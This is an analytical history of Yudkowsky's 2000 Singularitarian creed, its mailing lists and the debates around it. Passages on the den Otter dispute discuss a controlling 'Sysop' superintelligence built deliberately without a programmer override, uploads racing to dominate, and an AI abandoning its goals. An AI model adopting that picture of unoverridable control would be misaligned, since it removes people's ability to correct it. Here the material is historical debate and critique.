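# Yudkowsky's Singularitarian Principles (2000) and the early Singularitarian creed

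## Where the document came from

*The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) is a creed of nine principles by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who was 20 years old when he published it on 1 January 2000. He defined a Singularitarian as a person who thinks it desirable to create "a greater-than-human intelligence" through technology and who works to bring that about. He considered four of the principles part of the word's meaning and the other five descriptions of what people who use the word tend to think. He wrote mainly for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan, and who then met on a few mailing lists. Seven months later he helped found the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

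### Vinge's idea and More's format

Yudkowsky first came across the word "Singularity" in a paragraph by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. Vinge had tried to extrapolate technology straightforwardly and reached the point where people build minds better than their own. After that, something cleverer than the forecaster makes the important decisions, and the forecaster has no good way to predict them. Vinge compared this to a singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". His claim is about what a forecaster can know, and it gives no reason to think that life after that point will be good. A person could accept it and still want nothing to do with such machines.

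Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology, and what follows from it. Other people on the same lists meant a runaway in the speed of progress. Gordon Worley described the mechanism in his *Singularitarian FAQ*: an AI designs a processor twice as fast as the one it runs on, moves to the new processor, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes time T, the endless series takes T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T, so speed becomes infinite at a definite date. This assumes, though Worley didn't say so, that every doubling takes the same amount of design work. If each doubling instead takes g times the work of the one before, step n (counting from zero) lasts T(g/2)ⁿ, and the total is finite only if g is below 2. At g = 2 the machine doubles its speed at regular intervals forever, and no such date exists. Physical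 limits on processors would presumably end the series early in any case.

Yudkowsky's definition does not require any of this. One machine somewhat smarter than people would satisfy it, no matter how slowly the next one came. But he did not mind if a Singularitarian used the word in the other sense.

The creed's format comes from a different source, the numbered principles of the philosopher Max More. More led the Extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists, and Yudkowsky spent much of his time in the 1990s on their mailing list. More issued the group's beliefs as a short numbered list with a version number, like software. *The Extropian Principles*, version 2.6 (More, 1996), lists five: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Each has a summary of a few lines and, further down, an essay. More offered them as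 attitudes that Extropians hold "in common to various degrees" and warned that they "cannot replace independent thinking by the individual". Version 3.0 (More, 1998) added the subtitle "A Transhumanist Declaration".

Like More's list, Yudkowsky's text has short headings, a version number, a compact edition with a long companion commentary, and an assurance that the principles "surely are not articles of faith". The evidence that he modeled it on More's list is circumstantial but good. Yudkowsky read More's definitions critically. When More circulated a draft on the meaning of "extropy" in March 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: What is Extropy?*, told him "Never start by defining your idea as something it isn't". In October 2000 an Extropian named Elaine Walker urged the mailing list to go back to version 2.5 of More's principles, which she found "easy to remember and to chant", and Yudkowsky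 replied by asking what she thought of his.

More's principles are about how a person should live, and they mention the Singularity in only one sentence, as something that will come "in the eyes of some of us". Yudkowsky had wanted for some time to separate that idea from the rest. In a November 1996 message, which Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted back to him in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he wanted the word "Extropian" kept out of the group's publicity unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". Fifteen months later, in *Re: Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept*, Yudkowsky (1998) was willing to count the Extropians as a good thing to the extent that they helped bring about the Singularity, for example by encouraging researchers or improving the public image of AI.

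### From believer to activist

Yudkowsky did not invent the word "Singularitarian", which is usually credited to Mark Plus, an Extropian who coined many terms in the early 1990s. *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of an Extropian glossary, attributes to him a 1991 definition of the word as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The year is plausible, since the glossary dates several of Plus's other coinages to August 1991, but the support for it is thin. The entry cites no article or message from that year. It does cite Yudkowsky's creed, so it dates from at least nine years later. When More (2001) posted a revised list of Extropian neologisms that December, he remarked that he had not yet tried to add "singularitarian". Yudkowsky quoted the older definition in different words, describing a Singularitarian as an advocate of the idea that technological progress will bring about "a singularity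 in human history".

On either wording, the original Singularitarian is a person with an opinion, but Yudkowsky wanted a word for people with a project. According to his later account, preserved in the Alignment Forum's entry on Singularitarianism, Plus had not done much with the term, so when Yudkowsky decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word", got it, and defined it to involve activism. The request was a courtesy to a fellow list member, and although nobody can really own a word, it gave Yudkowsky some standing to say what this one meant.

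Yudkowsky redefined both parts of the word "Singularitarian". The ending "-arian" had meant a believer and now meant an active advocate, and "Singularity" now meant the event itself rather than the idea of it. The new definition excluded people who fully expected superhuman machines but dreaded them, who could have been Singularitarians under the old one. It also included people who thought the Singularity unlikely but worked to make it more likely, whom the old definition left out.

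### The mailing list of April 1999

Yudkowsky was already using "Singularitarian" to mean an activist in April 1999, although the glossary dates this redefinition to 2000. On 5 April, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced his new mailing list of that name to the Extropians and included a full charter. He wrote there that Singularitarians are interested in "bringing about the Singularity, as fast as possible", through what he called ultratechnologies, meaning technologies powerful enough to do it.

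Yudkowsky wanted to address three complaints about the Extropians list: people there said too little about what to do now, nobody in the conversation had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were bad. He tried to fix all three by choosing the members. Applicants had to send him a planned first post, a link showing why he should be begging them to join, or a summary of who they were and what they could contribute. He wanted an environment fit for "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". He had more than enough clever enthusiasts without money, so he openly held them to the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and topic discipline, while asking for almost no proof of dedication from "any random millionaire" with a vague interest.

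The topics were just as practical. Members could propose companies, offer spare web space, ask where to get a brain scan, or report how an interview about the Singularity had gone. When a member published an opinion as an article, another could respond and the author could reply, but the exchange had to stop there. Anyone who wanted to continue could write a new article a week later or take the matter to the Extropians.

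Yudkowsky also listed what members were not to discuss:

- whether a future is desirable in principle
- techniques of personal improvement
- philosophy, ethics and morality
- any question that did not bear on an immediate choice in reaching a reachable goal

The second and third items exclude much of what More's principles covered. The first item matters more, because desirability is half of the definition of a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky called questions about desirability "entirely legitimate" and sent them to the Extropians list. This is an ordinary rule for a working group. A committee organising a strike, for example, does not reopen the question of whether to have unions. His one exception let members briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. A member could therefore object to a particular company on ethical grounds, but one who had come to think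 the whole aim was a mistake had to say so elsewhere. As a result, members making plans would probably hear fewer doubts at the stage when the plans were easiest to change.

The charter also required a vote showing at least 80 per cent support before anyone announced what "Singularitarians believe". When Yudkowsky's creed came out the following January, he said one of its purposes was to make it easier to say "Singularitarians think" or "Singularitarians believe", claims for which he had originally required a vote.

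Yudkowsky denied in both the charter and the creed that he had any authority over other Singularitarians, and said that approving members gave him "only the job of guessing" who was one. His denial seems to have been sincere, but people noticed that he ran the list, had acquired the word "Singularitarian" and had written its definition. In September 2000 John Smart asked for a formal vote on whether to say "Singularians" instead, and John Grigg suggested "Eliezerarians". In *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, Yudkowsky (2000) told Grigg to wash his mouth out with soap.

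The list began on 11 April 1999. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 11 March, an error that goes back to Yudkowsky's charter, which dates the launch to "Sunday, March 11th". That year 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday, and Yudkowsky's covering message asked people not to post until 11 April.

### A plan, a second list and an institute

Yudkowsky published a companion piece, *The Plan to Singularity*, on the same day as the creed. The plan, which is copyrighted 1999 and 2000, sets out what Singularitarians as defined in the creed were supposed to do. Members of the list had known of it since 17 September 1999, when it was titled "Creating the Singularity". In it, as on the list, Yudkowsky assumed that his readers knew why a Singularity was desirable. He put his arguments that it was desirable in the creed, mostly under the five descriptive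 principles.

Yudkowsky's plan was to build a seed AI, an AI that repeatedly improves its own design until it far exceeds human intelligence. He wanted to do this before anyone developed molecular nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a war that could destroy humanity. He thought no single team could afford to write a mind, so volunteers would develop the core architecture as open-source software, businesses would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would pay for most of the improvements. A nonprofit, the "Singularity Institute", would fund the first prototype and the last stage. He estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, with $300,000 within reach so that the project could last three years. This would pay for two programmers, including himself. He did not want to be the founder, writing that the personality traits that go with founding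 an organisation "are not mine".

The first message on the next mailing list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much radical futurism people could take calmly, and the list was for those already at ease with the most extreme ideas. In a LessWrong memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, a former Extropian traces the community's beginning to SL4's split from the Extropians list. The 1999 list had split off in the same way ten months earlier. SL4 had room for the large speculative questions that the 1999 list's charter had excluded, though not for every question. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list, on which people generally preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again.

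Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines. Yudkowsky's own notes give the same month. The institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's new term for an AI designed to have goals that are benevolent towards humans.

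Once the institute existed, much of the plan that had called for it no longer applied, and by 1 September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the document obsolete. He now thought that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with far fewer resources, so the industry might be unnecessary, and the institute had no plans to work in the open. The strategy had lasted eight months. The creed lasted longer, probably in part because the definition of a Singularitarian does not specify how the work should proceed.

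Worley's FAQ is the last, or nearly the last, of these documents. It has no date, but he refers readers to SL4 and treats Friendly AI as familiar, so it cannot be earlier than 2000. His definition of a Singularitarian, a person who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", is a shorter version of Yudkowsky's. Worley was ambivalent about the creed as a whole. In one answer he says it outlines qualities that almost all Singularitarians have, and in another he calls Yudkowsky's principles "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be". The aim in the 1999 charter was to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, which became "as quickly and safely as possible" in the FAQ.

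### The versions of the text

In the first draft, version 0.1, Yudkowsky tried to make each principle an absolute test of who was a Singularitarian, one that would hold even for an AI. The definition therefore had to cover an AI that might work for the Singularity only as a temporary step towards some other goal, without any of the feelings of a friend or defender of a cause. He found that he had to qualify most of the principles until they "ceased to be interesting". The four that survived are the definitional principles. By his own account, they do not convey the spirit of Singularitarianism, so he kept the others as descriptions, which a person could reject, or events could disprove, without damage to the goal.

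Version 1.0 appeared on 1 January 2000. On 11 October, in the message that offered the principles to Elaine Walker, Yudkowsky (2000, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*) wrote, after looking them over, "I can see these need revision". He revised them six months later. The surviving text is the extended edition, version 1.0.2, dated 19 April 2001. He meant it as commentary on the compact edition, which is why, under each heading, he argues, digresses and jokes around a principle he expected the reader to know already.

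The institute began taking donations on April 8 of that year, after receiving its tax exemption. On April 18, Yudkowsky released version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI*, his long technical work on the subject. He revised the creed the next day and was still editing the Plan a week later.

The text is dated New Year's Day 2000 but contains later thoughts, so not every sentence in it is evidence of what Yudkowsky believed when he first published it. The references to the Singularity Institute are almost certainly additions, although one of them, a hope that things will pick up "with the creation of the Singularity Institute", would also have made sense in January 2000, when he was proposing such an institute. There is little doubt that the mention of Friendly AI was added later, because he contrasts it with his earlier view. "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical",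 he wrote, and in the next sentence, "Now, with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated."

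## The four principles that define a Singularitarian

The four definitional principles are Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. Yudkowsky's one-sentence definition of a Singularitarian suggests the first three but not Globalism, which excludes people who want the Singularity only for themselves.

### Singularity

Despite its name, this principle leaves open what a Singularitarian should expect. One may expect very fast economic growth that ends poverty and hunger. Another may expect machines to turn the whole planet into computers and upload every human mind to run on them in a private paradise. A third may agree with Vinge that prediction is pointless. Yudkowsky thought that all of them should arrive at about the same "rational distribution of efforts", so the principle excludes almost nobody who wants the Singularity.

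Yudkowsky gave no argument for this, and it holds only if all the expected outcomes are good and the same work leads to all of them. Someone who expects rapid growth has reason to support many kinds of research, while someone who expects a single AI to decide everyone's future has reason to worry first about that AI's goals. Yudkowsky's own work turned to an AI's goals once he stopped being sure that a superintelligence would be kind.

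The rest of the principle describes how the expectation changes the person who holds it. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who imagines the most intelligent being he can starts to reshape himself in its image. He will fall short even of that image, but on some decisions, especially those involving emotion or self-image, even a human idea of a superintelligence is more rational than people naturally are, and he can copy it. If he knows enough cognitive science, he can label parts of his own personality "anthropomorphic" and try to remove them, counteract them or use them.

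Yudkowsky is imitating a superintelligence he made up, which is a problem because he can imagine one that agrees with him. He and D. den Otter, an Extropian who expected superintelligences to be selfish, both did this in July 1999. Den Otter told Yudkowsky to "try to think like a SI", a superintelligence, and see that it would want total control. Yudkowsky told den Otter to try it himself, and imagined a superintelligence that had no use for selfishness because "Altruism is the default state of intelligence".

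### Activism

Activism excludes people who expect the Singularity and do nothing about it. Yudkowsky treated this principle as a matter of degree. It is 25 per cent true of someone who helps when an opportunity arises, 50 per cent true of someone who looks for opportunities, and 80 per cent true of someone who makes full-scale plans and creates opportunities. He did not say what would make it 100 per cent true, or what percentage a person needed to count as a Singularitarian, even though he had kept the principle because it could serve as a strict test.

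Yudkowsky argued that a major goal should lead a person to make new plans, so someone who only acts on opportunities as they arise does not have the Singularity as a major goal. But he knew that planning also takes talent and time, so he said the scale measures the will and dedication that usually lead to such activities, other things being equal. He also allowed that for now activism might "consist simply of waiting for something to do".

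This is fair to people without money or skills, but it removes most of the principle's force, because nobody can observe another person's will directly. To others, a dedicated activist who never finds anything to do looks the same as the passive believer whom Yudkowsky wanted to exclude.

His rule for his 1999 mailing list was more practical. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Singularitarians policy* that the list had no "lurkers" or "posters", "only Singularitarians". Someone trying to bring about the Singularity could join and not post for five years. People who were merely curious could not join, because members would be less willing to share proprietary ideas in front of them. He also thought curious people could probably help almost as much by reading the weekly summary he was thinking of sending to the Extropians. This rule also relied on people's own account of their aims, but Yudkowsky at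 least explained what harm the wrong people would cause.

### Ultratechnology

A Singularitarian has to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people cause through technology. Yudkowsky distinguished technology from magic the same way he distinguished science fiction from fantasy, by whether someone does a thing by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. For the same reason, a new personal philosophy, however brilliant, does not count as greater-than-human intelligence. That requires new hardware, such as an AI, an altered brain or a brain connected to a computer.

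"Natural" also rules out fate. Yudkowsky defined destiny as something that will happen regardless of what anyone does, and he said that Singularitarians work for the Singularity precisely because it is not destined. Worley was less careful in his FAQ, writing that Singularitarians view the Singularity as inevitable and therefore concentrate on making it safe. An event can be inevitable for ordinary physical reasons, but then activists can affect only its timing and how well it goes.

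Religious people can be Singularitarians. A Christian may believe that the Singularity will trigger Armageddon, as long as he uses separate words for the two. If he wants Armageddon itself, he should call himself an "Armageddonist". Ideally he mentions his belief once and then keeps quiet about it. The belief can be his motive or his opinion about the outcome, but he must keep it out of the engineering. Yudkowsky was strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" if the movement went public, and feared they would distort the idea or take it over. He did not object to magic as such, and would perform a ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one.

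The button and the spell are a joke with a serious purpose, but they don't mark the boundary very well. A voice-controlled computer acts when someone speaks the right words, but nobody considers it magic, because engineers can explain and repair the mechanism. Yudkowsky conceded that the underlying distinction between natural and mystical events "is not exactly clear".

A bigger problem with the rule about engineering is that an AI's goals are part of its design, and whoever chooses them has to rely on beliefs about what is good. If those beliefs are religious, he can't easily leave them out, whereas a bridge builder's beliefs about heaven need not affect the bridge.

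### The charge of a secular Rapture

James Hughes thought the Singularitarian movement resembled a religion, even though it kept religion out of its engineering. Hughes was a left-wing transhumanist who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, a less libertarian group than the Extropians. In the first version of his essay on transhumanist politics, he traced the idea of the Singularity to "the transcultural millenarian impulse", the recurring hope that a sudden event will transform the world and save the faithful. He called it a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and "relatively powerless" enthusiasts, referring to the Christian belief that God will take believers up to heaven at the end of the world. He thought libertarians liked it because it needed no collective action and would lift up a technical elite "while most likely wiping out everybody else".

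Yudkowsky replied on 6 January 2002 that John Bozeman's article, which Hughes had cited for the religious roots, mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence. He said that Singularitarians had technical arguments, and that a critic had to show these were insufficient before attributing the belief to religious fervor. He added that people had long told stories about winged angels, and this did not stop the Wright brothers from flying.

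Yudkowsky was right that the origin of a belief does not refute it. People may long for superhuman machines for the same reasons that others long for the Second Coming, and engineers may build the machines anyway. But he also claimed that wishing for a massive change for the better is no evidence of millenarianism unless someone can show that the change is not yet feasible. This does not follow. Whether a movement is millenarian depends on facts about the movement, such as what it promises and what it asks of its members, so it could be millenarian even if its technical arguments were correct. Hughes could have found some support in the creed, which has a principle called Apotheosis and describes people remaking themselves in the image of a superior being.

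Yudkowsky had better answers to the other two charges. He answered the claim that the Singularity needs no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He cited the creed, the institute's literature and the discussions on SL4 against the claim about the elite.

Two months later, Hughes (2002) revised the essay as *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* and granted that, among millenarian movements, belief in the Singularity is "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument." He now used the religious impulse to explain the idea's popularity instead of its roots. This is a better claim, because researchers could test it by asking people why the idea attracts them. He also compared the Singularity to Marx's revolution, another sudden, worldwide break that technology causes and nobody can see beyond.

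Hughes kept the claims about the Rapture and the elite, but his evidence for them was weak. His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had said that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Moravec sat on the Extropians' board, and his remark shows indifference to what happens to people rather than a plan to save the cleverest. Hughes's evidence for "relatively powerless" was a survey from early 2002. *The Politics of Transhumanism* reports in a note that 30 per cent of respondents earned less than $10,000 a year, many of them presumably students, and 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more, so the description fits only some of them. The respondents were also Extropians, and Yudkowsky insisted that the people interested in the Singularity were a separate group.

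### Globalism

Globalism forbids the kind of saved elite that Hughes describes. Yudkowsky explained the principle by comparison with the word "libertarian". A libertarian wants liberty for everyone, whether he is an altruist, thinks that other people's liberty protects his own, or is following his astrologer. Someone who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictatorship. Similarly, a Singularitarian has to want a Singularity for all of humanity, even if his motives are entirely selfish. Yudkowsky called someone who wants a private Singularity a "posthumanist".

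A Singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate he expects for most of humanity. If he is "in it for the godhood", he has to believe everyone else can have it too. If he thinks the first group to build an AI will control the universe, he has to be willing to let another Singularitarian build it. And if he thinks the Singularity will exterminate humanity and go on to better things, he has to believe it will exterminate him as well.

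The comparison with liberty fails in the last case. A libertarian offers others something most of them want, but a person who works towards everyone's death, including his own, imposes it on billions of people who have not agreed to it. His willingness to die with them doesn't make up for that. He still qualifies as a Singularitarian, although someone who wants to save only his own family does not.

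Yudkowsky also thought that a Singularity for only some people was unlikely in practice. He expected the forces involved to be so large that differences between humans would not matter, "like a tidal wave washing across a pond". But a superintelligence, unlike a wave, could choose to treat people differently, however powerful it was. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that someone who disagreed with him on this factual question could still be a Singularitarian.

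Yudkowsky also made Globalism part of the definition because he worried that people might hijack the idea and the movement would end up "being correctly called Nazis". This worry is sensible and gives a reason to keep certain people out, but it does not show that the word "Singularitarian" already excluded them.

### The dispute with den Otter

Two facts suggest that Yudkowsky may have written Globalism with den Otter in mind, though he did not say so. First, his example of a person who fails the test is someone who expects the first uploaded human to win everything and wants to be that human, which is close to what den Otter had argued for on the Extropians list in 1999. Second, when Yudkowsky had to name someone with such views in his reply to Hughes, he named den Otter and added that he could think of only two cases. The match is not exact, because den Otter wanted to be among the first,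 not necessarily the only one.

In March 1999 den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He thought any Power, the list's word for a godlike superhuman mind, was an unacceptable threat unless one became that Power oneself, because nobody could predict it and everyone would be at its mercy. Since he trusted no one, he proposed that a small group pool its money and brainpower and upload at the same time, which would in theory give every member an equal chance.

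Yudkowsky answered that if AIs turned hostile when they became Powers, uploaded humans almost certainly would too. Then only the first upload could win, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and nobody would have better than a 1 per cent chance. In July he gave uploading an "extremely optimistic" 1 per cent chance and a benevolent AI an "extremely pessimistic" 10 per cent, though his real estimate for the AI was 50 per cent. Den Otter asked who would get into a machine that kills its user 90 per cent of the time, and said the rational thing was to look for better odds. Yudkowsky replied that den Otter had not offered an option with better odds.

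The exchange lapsed, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened it on 12 March by proposing that programmers build a Sysop, a superintelligence that enforces basic rules so that no being can harm another. The Sysop would let den Otter upload and improve himself as much as he liked, but he could probably act on the outside world only through it. Yudkowsky thought this would not feel like a restriction, since anything that harmed nobody would be as easy as if den Otter were the Sysop himself.

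Den Otter asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He compared the plan to a government putting a chip in everyone's head to stop people from hurting each other, an idea the list would have hated. Yudkowsky replied that such a government would be intolerable because humans have evolved to be corruptible, and an AI has not. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, writing, "We'll just have to get it right the first time". He thought the anxiety an override would cause people was worse than the danger of not having one.

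He also argued that den Otter's group would end up building a Sysop anyway. Suppose a thousand people upload onto separate machines. If attack is stronger than defense, they fight until one is left. But having the whole solar system is not a thousand times as good as having a thousandth of it, so each should prefer a treaty. None can trust another human to enforce it, so they need a machine to do it.

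Den Otter doubted that a machine would stay trustworthy. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an AI with the goal of protecting humans could not sensibly destroy them as a threat to that goal. Den Otter replied that the AI might drop the goal, because of a glitch or for some reason no human could foresee. This was the stronger point. Yudkowsky admitted that a glitch was possible, but he thought a well-designed AI would be less likely to go wrong than a human mind mid-upgrade.

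On 14 March Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to a choice between two boxes. Box A, the Sysop, gave a 30 per cent chance of survival, and box B, uploading without a Sysop, gave 0.1 per cent. "Everything else is irrelevant," he wrote. Den Otter asked where the figures came from, and Yudkowsky answered that the 30 per cent was "pulled out of thin air" and that the 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry.

In the symmetry argument, N people upload with the same chance of surviving, and at most one survives. Their chances cannot add up to more than 1, so each person's chance is at most 1/N. If N = 1,000, that is at most 0.1 per cent.

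The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a particular group size and a single survivor. Den Otter disputed both assumptions. He expected a much smaller group, and with six people the ceiling rises to about 17 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that a smaller group would be less likely to get the technology.

The assumption that only one uploader survives matters more. Den Otter thought that the uploaders would probably deter one another, as nuclear powers do, and all live. Let d be the chance of such a truce among N people, and assume that uploading works and that without a truce they fight until one is left. Each person's chance of survival is then d + (1 − d)/N. For a thousand people, a 1 per cent chance of a truce raises this from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance makes uploading as good as the Sysop.

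Den Otter put his chances at 10 to 70 per cent. Yudkowsky was willing to give such a truce a 20 to 40 per cent chance of being stable once it existed, but he did not believe the group could reach one, because the first member to pull ahead would improve faster and faster and write a Sysop before anyone else could. So the 0.1 per cent depends on whether a thousand minds can improve themselves at the same speed, and neither man had evidence about that.

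Yudkowsky was prepared to defend a probability of 10 to 70 per cent for the Sysop. He argued that anyone who put the chance below 10 per cent would be claiming to know more about AI goals than anybody did. But ignorance does not justify a minimum of 10 per cent, because if the Sysop needs several things to go right and nobody knows the odds of any of them, the combined chance may be very small. Den Otter could make the same appeal to ignorance for uploading, and his own range was the same.

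If the 0.1 per cent ceiling holds, the AI's chance does not have to be near 30 per cent for the Sysop to be the better bet. Any chance above 0.1 per cent is enough for a person who cares only about survival, however much he dislikes giving up control. Den Otter pointed out that a made-up number could also be below 0.1 per cent.

For someone who wants more than survival, the comparison can instead favor uploading. Yudkowsky estimated that the Sysop would give each person 10⁴⁷ particles to compute with, and that a lone victor would get 10⁵⁶. He put the victor's chance between one in a billion and one in a thousand. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁵⁶ particles averages 10⁴⁷, while a 70 per cent chance of 10⁴⁷ averages only 0.7 × 10⁴⁷, so uploading gives more particles on average across his whole range. His case for the Sysop therefore also needed the premise that extra matter soon stops making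 life much better. That premise is plausible, and den Otter accepted that he would take a certain small share over a one-in-six-billion chance of everything.

Using only two categories also leaves out the option of waiting. Yudkowsky excluded it because he thought delay would probably lead to the nanotechnology war he feared.

Yudkowsky told den Otter that he was not asking him to give up his selfishness, because the correct action was the same for egoists and altruists. This agrees with Globalism, under which motives don't matter. But an egoist who supports a Singularity for everyone because of the odds will do so only as long as the odds favor it. If uploading alone became the better bet, he would have the same reason to go back to pursuing a private Singularity. He would then no longer qualify as a Singularitarian under Globalism, but that would not give him a reason to stop.

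## The five principles that describe the community

The principle of Globalism allows a Singularitarian to have any motive. The five descriptive principles are Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression. In them, Yudkowsky described the motives and habits he hoped most Singularitarians would share.

### Apotheosis, Intelligence and Independence

Apotheosis is the hope that every human being will be able to live forever and keep growing in mind and character. Yudkowsky called this the "Grand Prize", but he did not promise it. He thought superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for spare atoms. He allowed that the superintelligences might be right to do this, in which case people clever enough to understand the issues would agree and kill themselves. He refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against an "ultimate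 good", if one existed.

He also had a more ordinary reason, which was that 150,000 people die every day. He wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to stop all of it, and that this had freed him from the usual guilt of living in a rich country. This feeling isn't evidence that the work helps, because someone who sincerely tries but makes things worse can feel the same way.

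Under the "Intelligence" principle, Yudkowsky argued that a smarter mind may see moral arguments that people cannot. He wrote that a Neanderthal could not have followed his argument, and that he would have got everything wrong himself without what he had learned in the previous five years. He expected there was at least as much left to learn, including some argument as deep as any he knew. He called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

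This is a good reason to doubt one's present moral views. It does not show that a smarter mind will act on better ones, because a mind can understand a moral argument perfectly and not care about it. Some of Yudkowsky's examples also fit the conclusion badly. His own five years of learning and the progress from Socrates to the twentieth century both took place in ordinary human brains, so they show the value of time and discussion at least as much as the value of new hardware.

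Yudkowsky also applied the principle to the movement. He admitted that he might be a fanatic but was determined not to be a stupid one. He would therefore keep his sense of humor and never excuse cloudy thinking just because it served the cause.

Independence means that each Singularitarian treats the Singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill, so Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Yudkowsky saw the three as allies with "shared ulterior motives" and no leader. Alice is using Bob to get the Singularity she wants, and Carol is using him to spend more time writing AIs. He rejected the common view that Alice is Bob's patron, that Bob should be grateful, and that Carol should do what Bob tells her.

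This may get rid of gratitude, but some people still have power over others. If Carol decides that Bob's design is dangerous, Bob can hire someone else, and Alice can stop paying them both. People who share a goal also need a way to decide how to reach it. Yudkowsky warned that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the others did, and called it "a potential rather than an actuality".

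When John Grigg joked about "Eliezerarians" in September 2000, Yudkowsky answered, "This is not a cult", and sent him to read the Principle of Independence. He said that other people cared what he thought only because they were walking in the same direction. Ten minutes later he added that if his "sacred words" turned out to be wrong, he would go out "with last week's dishwater", though he qualified this with "That's the theory, anyway".

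### Solidarity and the case for speed

Solidarity is the claim that the Singularity is in the interest of humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky thought that humanity's best chance of survival was to create it "as fast as possible". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, no matter what safeguards are in place.
2. A superintelligence can have a conscience, and a weapon cannot.
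3. It is therefore better for the superintelligence to come first.
4. Delay would leave humanity with the same two options, and many people now alive would die of old age in the meantime.
5. A long delay would also require coercion, which would drive the work into secrecy, probably under rogue states or terrorists.

"Sooner or later" covers a long time, since Yudkowsky talked about both the next thousand years and the million years in which evolution alone would produce superintelligence. His urgency in 2000 came from his belief that a war fought with nanotechnology was probably close, not from these timescales.

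Yudkowsky also argued that no species could go on forever with minds like ours. If one could, an older species would have filled the universe by now, including Earth. But superintelligences could presumably spread at least as easily, and nobody has seen them either. He admitted he could not think of any outcome for an intelligent species that fit the evidence.

A superintelligence can have a conscience, but the first one might not. Eugene Leitl (2000) pressed this point on the Extropians list in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, demanding proof instead of "nebulous goals". He asked how programmers could predict a mind while it grew by many orders of magnitude, and how they could guarantee that it would obey their constraints at every step. He also asked how one piece of code could formally predict what another would do in all circumstances, which he thought would require getting around Gödel's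 theorem on the limits of formal proof.

The appeal to Gödel sets too strict a standard. No general method can predict the behavior of every possible program, but an engineer can still prove things about one program that he wrote with the proof in mind. Yudkowsky had no such proof. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that an AI that cares about people would not choose to stop caring, because people would get hurt, and that Gandhi did not choose to become evil for the same reason. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI will deliberately change its goals, but it is less help against the kind of glitch that den Otter had worried about. Yudkowsky claimed only that trying hard to build a Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting, not that it was perfectly safe.

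He gave a better argument against waiting in the same work. More computing power makes an AI easier to build, until eventually a lone hacker could do it, but it does not obviously make good goals easier to give the AI. The longer humanity waits, the less the first builder needs to understand. This is a strong reason to start early on the theory of Friendly AI, but a weaker reason to build the AI early, because delay also gives people more time to find the theory, which they will still have when faster computers arrive.

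### The cost of a year's delay

Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year. About six billion people were alive when the creed came out, so a year's delay would kill 0.9 per cent of them, assuming that the Singularity would have saved everyone who died that year. Extinction would kill all six billion. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points, for example from 20 per cent to 19, it saves more people than it kills.

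If the Singularity might go wrong, an even smaller improvement in the odds justifies a delay, because people who die during the wait lose only a chance of being saved. In March 1999 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most. At 30 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance by about 0.3 percentage points.

These sums leave out everyone who has not been born. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) included them and estimated that even biological humans could settle nearby galaxies in such numbers that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should care about safety rather than speed, even though the estimate seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future is a billion years long, a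 year's delay loses a billionth of it, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth, so that reduction is worth a delay of ten million years.

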